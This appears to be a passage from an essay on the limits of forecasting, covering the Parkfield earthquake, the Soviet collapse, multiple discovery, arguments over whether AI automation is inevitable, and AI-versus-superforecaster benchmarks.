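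The predicted date was wrong partly because of how Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake. The five gaps before the forecast were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. If we keep all of them and allow for the small sample, a 95% range for the next earthquake runs from 1966 to about 2010. That range includes 2004, but it would have been too wide to help much in deciding when to have instruments and emergency crews ready. CISN also attributes the forecast's narrow window to the assumption about 1934, and says the 2004 earthquake was not late by current models.

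Instruments did not help predict the date either. Sensors for strain, water level, and electric and magnetic fields recorded nothing statistically unusual before the earthquake, according to Harris and Arrowsmith's *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (2006). Several research groups had also calculated that, long before 2004, the fault had regained all the strain released in 1966. An earthquake at nearby Coalinga in 1983 may have relieved some of the stress, but that would explain a delay of only a few years. Harris and Arrowsmith conclude that forecasts of damaging shaking will likely have to remain probabilistic.

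Parkfield has since had a second dated forecast. In 2020, Giovanni Sebastiani and Luca Malagnini published a method based on how the fault's small daily earthquakes spread out and bunch together. Applied to old data, it gave a very accurate date for the 2004 earthquake. *Seismic attenuation and stress on the San Andreas Fault at Parkfield* (Malagnini, Nadeau and Parsons, 2024) reports that the method put the next one in mid-2024. But in August 2026, *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake* (Hearn, 2026) still listed the 2004 earthquake as the most recent. The US Geological Survey (USGS), where Bakun and Lindh worked, states in *Can you predict earthquakes?* that a prediction must give the date, place and magnitude, and that nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake.

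### Hazard rates

LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* compares the wait at Parkfield to a man's wait for a late bus. The longer he waits, the more he may feel the bus must be about to come, but he may also start to suspect that it isn't running today. Which belief is more reasonable depends on the hazard rate, which here is the chance that the bus will come in the next minute, given that it hasn't come yet.

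If the hazard rates in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance that the event hasn't happened after n years is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃) … (1 − hₙ).

Here are four events that all start with a 5% chance in the first year:

| Hazard rate | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years | Chance that it ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by one percentage point a year | 63% | Almost 100% | 100% |
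| Stays at 5% | 40% | 92% | 100% |
| 5% divided by the number of the year | 14% | 20% | 100% |
| Halves every year | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The event is certain to happen eventually in the first three rows, but not in the last. It is certain if the hazard rates add up to infinity, and may never happen if they add up to a finite number. In the third row they add up to infinity so slowly that the event takes more than 500,000 years to become more likely than not, so a prediction that it will happen eventually is correct but has no practical use.

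Forecasters rarely know the hazard rate, and a long wait without the event should lower their estimate of it. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event either has a constant 5% chance of happening each year or can't happen at all, and considers the two equally likely. After 50 years without the event, the forecaster should think there is only a 7% chance that the 5% rate is right.

The seismologists at Parkfield had good reason not to do the same in 1993, because their evidence of the pressure didn't depend on the earthquake arriving. Surveyors had been measuring distances across the fault since 1969, and lasers could detect changes of about a millimetre over several kilometres. The plates were still moving and the patch was still mostly stuck. The missed date was evidence against the timetable, but hardly a reason to think the strain would never be released.

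### Forecasts of the Soviet collapse

A few people foresaw the end of the Soviet Union, although the strain on a government can't be measured the way the strain on a fault can. The dissident Andrei Amalrik wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in 1969, when most observers in East and West took the country's survival for granted. Lipset and Bence (1994) summarise his argument in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*. Educated professionals wanted the rule of law, while workers and collective farmers were discontented. If living standards stopped rising, anger would erupt into violence. The regime was becoming too rigid to respond and would be unable to hold down the nationalism of its many peoples.

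Amalrik expected a war with China to trigger the collapse, and anarchy to follow. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 without such a war, and Lipset and Bence describe the transition as relatively peaceful. Amalrik was right about the collapse and several of the weaknesses behind it, but wrong about the trigger and off by about seven years on the date.

Around 1980, the American sociologist Randall Collins used a theory about empires to reach a similar conclusion about the Soviet Union, which had taken on more territory and military commitments than it could support. He thought that extensive decline would become very likely before the twenty-first century, and that central power would break down and Russia would lose the Baltic states, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia. Academic journals were reluctant to publish this, and it first appeared in his 1986 book of essays. *On collapse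 of USSR*, a message on a sociologists' mailing list, describes the mechanism as overextension in foreign wars, which destabilise a regime and make it look illegitimate when it loses them. The Soviet army did withdraw from Afghanistan in 1989 without having won. But historians also give large roles to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the failed coup of August 1991, neither of which Collins foresaw. In another message on the list, *re: collapse* (Sanderson, 1995), a colleague accepted that Collins had made the prediction but suspected that its success might be luck.

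Most specialists did worse. Lipset and Bence report that in 1987 virtually all Western experts expected Gorbachev's reforms to stay within the communist system. William Odom, a US Army analyst, argued that if Gorbachev wanted fundamental change, the chances of controlling it were "virtually nil", and inferred that he must want something more modest. The first step was right, and it amounts to a conditional forecast of the collapse. But Odom wrongly assumed that a leader would not start something so dangerous.

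The sociologist Daniel Bell had already explained why this kind of mistake is likely. He distinguished slow changes that develop largely by themselves, such as a falling rate of economic growth, from changes that rulers decide to make. Social scientists can often chart the first kind, but decisions depend on accident, folly and "simple human cantankerousness". A forecast of collapse involves both, because a decline can last a long time unless someone does something that ends it.

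### Why revolutions surprise people

The economist Timur Kuran offered another explanation after the revolutions of 1989. People who live under a repressive government hide what they really think, so nobody knows how many others would join a protest. Each person has a threshold, the number of people who must already be protesting before they join.

In a hypothetical town of ten people, one will protest alone. Two others will each join once there are two protesters, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine respectively. The lone protester attracts nobody, and the town looks calm. But if one of the people who needed two protesters becomes slightly angrier and needs only one, that person joins. There are then two protesters, which is enough to bring in the next person, and so on until all ten are in the street.

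Only one person changed, and only slightly, so a survey of average anger would have shown almost no change, even if everyone had answered honestly. The people themselves would have been surprised, since none of them knew the others' thresholds. Kuran adds that revolutions look inevitable afterwards because people who kept quiet about their discontent now talk about it freely, and some exaggerate it.

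Kuran's argument implies that it is very hard to predict when a revolution will happen, but it doesn't rule out identifying which governments are at risk. A government that most people privately dislike could fall quickly, while one they support could not fall in this way. The argument also weakens the claim that an unpopular government must fall sooner or later. If nobody's threshold changes, the town can stay calm indefinitely, even with nine people who would be glad to see the government go.

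### Forecasts that failed

People remember Amalrik and Collins because they were right. To judge their methods, we would need to know how many others made similar forecasts and were wrong. If fifty commentators each predict the collapse of a different government and one government falls, one commentator will seem to have foreseen it, even if all fifty were guessing.

Failed predictions are easy to find. Marxists predicted the collapse of capitalism for more than a century. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), Gordon Chang gave the Chinese state ten years at most. Lipset and Bence mention that nearly all of social science wrongly expected ethnic loyalties to fade as countries industrialised. Marxists and their opponents both expected this, so a prediction can fail even when rival schools agree on it.

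Other writers also thought the Soviet Union might collapse. In 1969 Zbigniew Brzezinski, later the US national security adviser, edited a book of fourteen essays on the country's future. Lipset and Bence count six that treated collapse as a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. Since several people had seen similar weaknesses, it is less likely that Amalrik was just a lucky outsider. But "a serious possibility" is so vague that the forecast would not have been wrong if the Soviet Union had survived.

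Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that most couldn't be scored because they were too vague or too hard to check, so nobody knows the overall failure rate. It includes a precise forecast from 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Demographers have an advantage because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born.

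### Experts' forecasts over 25 years

One study avoids the problem of selective memory because it collected the forecasts in advance. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked people to estimate the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders, including secessions. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

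They scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
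| Experts' average score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Average worsening for each extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation did clearly better than other forecasters. They also beat a formula that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known at the time. Experts on borders had no such advantage, and accuracy on that subject fell two and a half times as fast. One plausible reason is that a nuclear programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, while a border can move after a single decision to invade.

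This evidence is more limited than the number of forecasts suggests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and the study had 4 proliferation experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters what they call a sporting chance. When they checked how the scores would change if history had gone differently, they found that the experts' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

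Forecasters can also miscalculate how risk accumulates over long periods. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two tempting but wrong shortcuts, adding the yearly risks to get 100% and averaging them to get 1%. Even the correct calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for a hundred years, which few people could defend for any political danger.

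### Signs along the way

In the 2024 discussion of AI forecasts, one participant asked for intermediate predictions, like those for an asteroid or an epidemic. Another replied that a correct theory might not give any warning signs before the point of no return. Each side was right about some processes.

An epidemic can't infect millions without first infecting thousands, because each case comes from an earlier one. Other processes build up steadily but end abruptly. Malagnini and colleagues describe laboratory experiments with rock which suggest that whether a break can be predicted depends on how many flaws the material has. In rock with many small flaws, cracks gradually join up under pressure, and researchers could usually predict when the sample would break. A material with very few flaws, such as glass, breaks without such warning, at an inherently unpredictable time.

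| Process | What a forecaster can check beforehand |
|---|---|
| An asteroid on course for the Earth | Its position every night |
| An epidemic | The number of cases |
| An earthquake | The strain on the fault, but so far no reliable sign that it is about to slip |
| A revolution | Living standards, health and public finances, but not people's private thresholds |
| The decay of one radioactive atom | Nothing about that atom, only how fast others of its kind decay |

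The more strongly a theory implies a sign, the more the sign's absence counts against the theory. Suppose a theory has a 50% chance of being right, and a sign has a 10% chance of appearing if the theory is wrong. If the sign has a 90% chance of appearing when the theory is right, its absence lowers the chance that the theory is right to 10%. If the sign has only a 20% chance of appearing when the theory is right, its absence lowers that chance only to 47%.

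Foreshocks at Parkfield were a weak sign of this sort. Only two of the five earthquakes since 1901 had a magnitude 5 foreshock, and Bakun and Lindh mention a magnitude 4.9 shock in 1975 that resembled an early foreshock from 1934 but was not followed by a main earthquake. Strain was a much stronger sign. If surveyors had found that the patch had begun to creep freely, seismologists would have had to drop the forecast.

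The Soviet Union had signs of strain too. In the 1970s and 1980s, the demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet sources to show that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger. Lipset and Bence say that no other country had both trends. These trends supported Amalrik's picture of a decaying system, and people could not hide them as easily as their opinions. But they didn't show that the system would collapse. As late as 1989, Brzezinski listed renewed stagnation as one of five possible futures for the country.

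Forecasters can therefore reasonably refuse to predict a final warning, but they should still be able to say what is building up and how to measure it. This applies to people who expect a sudden disaster from AI, whether or not they give a date, as much as to seismologists. If the early stages are hard to observe, forecasters may be able to use a smaller case instead. The participant who asked for intermediate predictions gave the example of nuclear war. Nobody has seen a nuclear war kill billions of people, but anyone who predicts that one would should be able to explain how a single bomb could kill millions, and others can check much of that explanation against Hiroshima and later weapons tests.

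## Inventions made more than once

An invention can come from anyone with the right knowledge and a reason to try. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied to the US Patent Office for a telephone patent. Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat for a telephone the same day, giving notice that Gray meant to apply for a patent later. Bell got the patent. His was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth, according to *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025).

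If Bell had given up in 1875, someone else would probably have produced a telephone within a few years, but hardly anyone had predicted one. Bell and Gray were both trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire by giving each its own musical tone, because that was what telegraph companies wanted. Gray saw so little commercial value in the telephone that he went back to work on the telegraph. The double invention suggests that the telephone didn't depend on one person, but it doesn't show that people could have predicted it.

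Aluminium smelting is a better example of an invention that people could have forecast. Chemists could already make the metal, but only expensively, so anyone who found a cheap method could expect to get rich. Dynamos had recently made large electric currents affordable. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found that they could make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Smelters still use this process. A forecaster in 1880 could reasonably have expected a cheap electrical method, but would not have guessed that a recent graduate in Ohio would find it.

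### Counts of multiple discovery

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries from histories of science and technology that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton reported in 1961 on 264 cases he had studied with Elinor Barber, and the psychologist Dean Simonton analysed 579 in 1979.

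| Number of independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Simonton's cases | Prediction if discoverers are spread at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 449 | 435 |
| 3 | 51 | 104 | 116 |
| 4 | 17 | 18 | 23 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 | 1 |

Merton, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, called multiple discovery "in principle the dominant pattern" in science. One of his reasons was that researchers often drop a project when someone else publishes the answer, so several others may have been close to making a discovery that is credited to one person. That must be true of some discoveries, but by the same reasoning almost any discovery could count as a potential multiple.

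Like the lists of convergent traits in biology, these lists leave out everything that happened only once. Simonton estimated the missing part with a model of chance. The historian Derek de Solla Price had earlier imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. Some apples attract two or three hands, and about 37% attract none. The last column of the table assumes that each possible discovery attracts 0.8 discoverers on average, so that the chance of exactly k discoverers is

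e^(−0.8) × 0.8ᵏ / k!

This fits Simonton's cases well. But the same formula implies that 36% of possible discoveries have one discoverer and 45% have none. Nearly two thirds of actual discoveries would then be made only once, contrary to Merton's view. If a second generation searched just as hard, the share still undiscovered would fall to 20%, and a third would reduce it to 9%. A discovery could therefore be very likely in the long run but have only about an even chance of being made in the first generation.

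In the model, all discoveries are equally easy. Suppose there were also a thousand discoveries that only one particular person could have made. Each would have one discoverer or none, so adding them would not change the table. A list of multiples therefore can't rule out that many important discoveries depended on a single person.

The counts also depend on which discoveries are treated as the same. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both invented an electric lamp, but Swan's early lamps used a thick carbon rod with low electrical resistance. Edison's thin, high-resistance filament made it affordable to run many lamps from one generator. The two men made the same invention if it is defined as an electric lamp, but perhaps not if it is defined as a lamp suitable for lighting a city. The historian Thomas Kuhn found a similar problem with twelve people said to have discovered the conservation of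 energy between about 1830 and 1850, who hardly ever said quite the same thing.

Timing is another problem. Only about a fifth of Merton's multiples happened within a year, and about a third took ten years or more. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists reported rediscovering them in 1900. Someone who predicted in 1860 that biologists would soon understand heredity would have been right about the discovery, but it had little effect on biology until 1900.

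More recent counts have not settled the dispute. The law professor Mark Lemley argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that separate teams invented almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied that Lemley had misread the history of important cases, including Edison's lamp. Michaël Bikard looked for scientific papers that came out close together and that later researchers habitually cite together. This method lets people in the field judge whether two discoveries are the same, but it misses teams that gave up after losing a race. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found some of those teams in a database where biologists deposit protein structures before publishing. Two teams working on the same protein are clearly after the same result, though few inventions are as easy to match as proteins.

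### Double discoveries by AI

Showing that two inventions were made independently can be as hard as showing that they are the same invention. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method exists for computing the permanent, which is the sum of certain products of the entries in a square table. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts some of them, and computers can calculate it quickly. Specialists write the conjecture as VP ≠ VNP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic published a proof of it in November 2026 and OpenAI published another a few hours later.

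miho, in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, calls the proofs independent, but the evidence for this is incomplete. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), OpenAI said that it had reached its result on 6 November but gave no evidence. Its proof came with about 440,000 lines of computer-checked code, which would be a lot to produce in the 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's appeared. OpenAI therefore probably didn't copy Anthropic's published proof. However, the paper by Anthropic's model Claude cites a manuscript by OpenAI, and it is unclear what Claude took from it, if anything.

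The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the two proofs use similar-looking techniques. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明*, reports that they share some ideas but differ at key steps. The results also differ slightly, since Anthropic's proof gives a higher minimum for the number of steps needed, while OpenAI's also covers methods that only approximate the permanent. Even if neither company saw the other's work, both models had learned from much of the same mathematical literature, so the two proofs are poor evidence of what two isolated groups would do.

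The common cause is much clearer in a case from July 2026, which the journalist Peter Hall describes in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*. Seyoon Ragavan at MIT and a pair of professors in California submitted papers three hours apart that solved the same problem in quantum cryptography. Ragavan and one of the professors had heard a speaker pose the question earlier that month, and both teams used the same AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years before. The new model made the solution much easier to find, and it became available to both teams at the same time.

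Sometimes even the people involved can't be sure two groups worked independently. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A dispute over credit followed, and Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company denied any ties to other research. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI says it contacted another team after finishing its proof, because a rumour had led it to believe the team had a solution too. It says it saw none of the team's work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the team's use of its products had helped improve its models.

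### The arithmetic of many routes

An invention can be very likely when there are several routes to it, even if each route will probably fail. If five independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%.

Now suppose that all five routes need one shared precondition, such as cheap electricity, and that it has only a 40% chance of being met. The total can't exceed 40%, however many routes there are. If each route still has a 30% chance overall, it must have a 75% chance when the precondition holds, because 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. With n routes that are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is then

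0.4 × (1 − 0.25ⁿ).

| Number of routes, each with a 30% chance | Independent routes | Routes with the shared precondition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 39.96% |
| 10 | 97% | Almost 40% |
| 20 | 99.9% | Almost 40% |

Each route has the same 30% chance in both columns, so someone who looks only at the individual routes would see no difference between the columns. The forecaster has to ask what could make all the routes fail together. Inventors spent centuries designing perpetual motion machines that used wheels, magnets, weights and water. All the designs needed energy to come from nowhere, so another thousand would not have helped, even though a list of them would have looked like many separate chances.

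A shared precondition can also explain why different people make the same invention at about the same time. Before dynamos, nobody could have smelted aluminium cheaply with electricity, and afterwards several people could try at once. Simultaneous discovery is therefore evidence that someone else would have made the invention if the inventor hadn't, but it is often also evidence that nobody could have made it without the precondition.

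### "The future of AI is already written"

Barnett and colleagues use multiple discovery to argue that people have little control over which technologies they end up with. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor. In their view, physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine in advance the order in which people discover technologies, and someone soon takes the next step once the prerequisites are in place. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

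Their second argument is that isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separated from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet both societies had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. From this they argue that AI that fully replaces workers will outcompete AI that only assists them, so full automation is inevitable and people can only choose whether to hasten it. They also think full automation is desirable because it would bring wealth and medical advances.

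The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to join. They have an obvious interest in persuading potential recruits that someone else would do the work anyway, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

Farming is probably the best historical example of an invention made more than once. People took it up independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. But these regions all shared the warmer, steadier climate that followed, which is a plausible precondition for farming. Some of the other examples are weaker. Spain, for instance, got the zero from India through Arabic mathematics rather than inventing it.

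Luke Drago gives counterexamples in *Technocalvinism*. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, even though they built roads and could have pushed carts by hand. The Romans made very durable concrete, and later builders lost the recipe for nearly two thousand years. Many societies never formed a state. Drago accepts that technologies depend on earlier ones, but argues that people can still choose which of the available steps to take first. For example, tools for cyberattacks don't have to come before tools for defence.

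The toys are a problem for the claim that societies converge on the most efficient solution. Barnett and colleagues could answer that carts were less useful without oxen or horses to pull them. That answer would make convergence depend on local conditions, as it did for the snails and lizards, so a forecaster would have to know those conditions to predict it.

Drago also calls their position unfalsifiable. If people develop a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that its advantages were decisive, and if people don't, that its advantages were too small or that not enough time has passed. They could avoid this by naming the decisive technologies in advance. They have done so for AI, so a lasting worldwide refusal to build it would count against them. But they give no date for full automation, so a delay of fifty years would still be consistent with their forecast.

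Drago's other objection, that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable don't need to do anything to bring it about, is less convincing. Barnett and colleagues say people can affect when automation arrives, which gives them a reason to work on it. The stronger reply is that the timing may change the result. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, argues that the market for AI that helps workers will be strongest while ordinary people still earn enough to be powerful customers. If companies automate most jobs first, that market may never develop. This would be path dependence, as when a keyboard layout becomes standard because typists learned it first.

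### Cloning and nuclear power

The two sides interpret the same cases of restraint differently. Scientists announced the first clone of an adult mammal, Dolly the sheep, in 1997, and cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues accept that this looks like a counterexample, but answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. Their answer is reasonable, but it makes cloning weak evidence for either side, because people can easily resist a technology that few of them want.

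Nuclear power is a better test because it is plainly useful. Barnett and colleagues say that countries could restrict it only because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power were available instead. That helps explain why they could restrict it, but countries with access to much the same technology still used it to very different extents. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, the United States gets about a fifth, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. A forecaster who knew that someone would build a reactor could not have predicted from that how much any of these countries would use nuclear power.

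Drago adds that substitutes don't always appear by themselves. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. This counts against the claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose, but it doesn't show that people can permanently give up a technology that has no good substitute.

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the right comparison for AI because neither has a substitute. Several countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop their spread. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and by 2025 only nine did. This record is much stronger evidence that some country will build such a weapon than that every country able to build one will.

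They also list attempts at control that failed, including limits on printing, Britain's ban on exporting machinery and American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. Successful restraint is harder to notice, because the only evidence of it may be an idea nobody pursued. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts had collected examples of valuable technologies people had slowed or avoided, such as geoengineering and some kinds of medical research. Neither list shows how often restraint works, because nobody has a full list of the attempts.

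Attempts to prevent an invention probably have the best chance when they restrict something every route to it requires. Stopping one inventor achieves little if five others are close behind. If every route to superhuman AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, governments could try to limit the supply of chips. They would have to keep tightening that limit if researchers learned to do the same work with less computing power.

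### What Barnett rejected in 2024

Barnett seems to have changed sides since the 2024 discussion, where he rejected confident forecasts of catastrophe from AI. A year later, he and his co-authors confidently predicted an end point and thought human choices could do little more than change its date.

A forecast that people will build AI that can do every job doesn't imply that this AI will destroy humanity. Many companies and governments have reasons to build such an AI, and if one fails another can continue, so the forecast can be right even if nobody knows who will succeed. Whether the AI destroys humanity depends on other things, such as what it is trying to do, who controls it and how people respond. Similarly, a telephone was likely to appear soon after 1876 whatever happened to Bell, but that didn't determine how people would use it. From 1893 a company in Budapest used telephone lines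 to deliver news and concerts to subscribers, much as radio stations did later.

Barnett had already made an exception for end states that people have strong reasons to expect, such as those of chemical reactions. He can argue that economic competition and the record of multiple discovery are strong reasons to expect automation, and that nothing comparable supports the forecast of extinction. His opponents can accept his claim about automation and dispute the one about extinction.

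The same distinction applies to his own essay. Multiple discovery provides some evidence that people will build fully automated AI, but no evidence that the benefits will far outweigh the drawbacks. That forecast is about the technology's consequences, so it needs separate support, as does the forecast of catastrophe. Someone in 1940 who knew that several countries had competent nuclear physicists could reasonably have predicted an atomic bomb. It would have been much harder to predict that two cities would be bombed with it in 1945 and that no country would use a nuclear weapon in war during the next eighty years.

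## Forecasting and persuasion contests between AI and people

A superhuman AI planning years ahead would also find it hard to foresee what people will do with new inventions. Go programs became superhuman in a game with fixed rules, no luck and nothing hidden from either player, so their success is little evidence of how much skill helps in politics, business or war. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that it helps much less there.

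### Long-term plans in a chaotic world

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass humans in fields such as software engineering and hacking, where people can test work as soon as it is finished. It may take years to find out whether a strategy for a company or a country works, and the result depends on the decisions of many other people. Beyond some point, as with the weather, a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. They conclude that AI could have a large advantage over humans as an engineer but might have little or none as a chief executive.

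Barak and Edelman also think that people facing an AI with long-term goals would have help from their own AI systems, which would do short-term work such as writing software and securing computers. The contest people usually imagine leaves out this help. They compare a company run entirely by AI with one whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers. The all-AI company gains an advantage only if AI is better than a person at the work the other company still leaves to a person.

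As evidence, they cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became doctors averaged 7.4, compared with 6.7 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees and 6.2 for mayors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. But chief executives of the larger companies scored higher than those of small ones, who averaged 5.8. The averages are also within one standard deviation of each other, so they are very weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

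A reader of the essay objected on different grounds, arguing that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a big advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives a more mathematical reason to expect diminishing returns. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so better measurements extend a forecast only logarithmically. If the error doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold, the forecast lasts 10 days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would extend it to 20 days, and measurements a million times as precise to 30. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable even to a superintelligence, which would make people harder to manipulate. They leave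 open how far the chaos seen in single neurons affects a whole brain.

A general who can predict events 20 days ahead might still easily beat one who can predict only 10. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a reader also pointed out that a capable system would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable events. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 °C without a weather forecast. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that needs a long chain of events to go exactly as expected, but a much smaller one for an agent that can keep correcting its course.

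In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar view easier to test. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit in both areas, and that chance causes most of the remaining error.

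### How much chance leaves to skill

The scoring rule that Tetlock used for experts' forecasts shows what such a limit would look like. Suppose an event has probability p given everything that a forecaster could know, and the forecaster says q. The average squared error is then

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Skill can reduce only the second term. If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% scores 0.22. It would take a great many questions to notice the difference.

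The limit also depends on what the forecaster could know. If a new poll raises p from 70% to 95%, the unavoidable error falls from 0.21 to about 0.05. An AI that finds information nobody else has looked for could therefore beat a limit that seemed fixed.

### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Software generates half the questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on the market questions.

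The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in 2024, and AI systems have been answering different questions since. ForecastBench adjusts for the questions' difficulty, but the institute acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, added in *Not So Fast* that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered from a sports database. It also suspected that the systems were copying market prices, because they can see a recent price for each question and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

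*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the prices they were shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, so these values are some evidence of real skill.

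ForecastBench's baseline models depend heavily on the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged.

### Professionals against bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids some of these problems by giving people and AI the same new questions. According to its analysis of spring 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions set for the bots, which could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

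On a yes-or-no question, a one-point lead means giving about 1% more probability, in relative terms, to what happened. If the professionals gave the right answer a probability of 50%, a 20-point deficit would mean the bots gave it 41%.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
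| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. The last interval in the table is an estimate from that p-value. If scores varied as much from question to question as they did in spring, it would take nearly 19,000 questions to tell a real lead of 0.26 points from luck.

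Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

### Still improving, or close to the limit?

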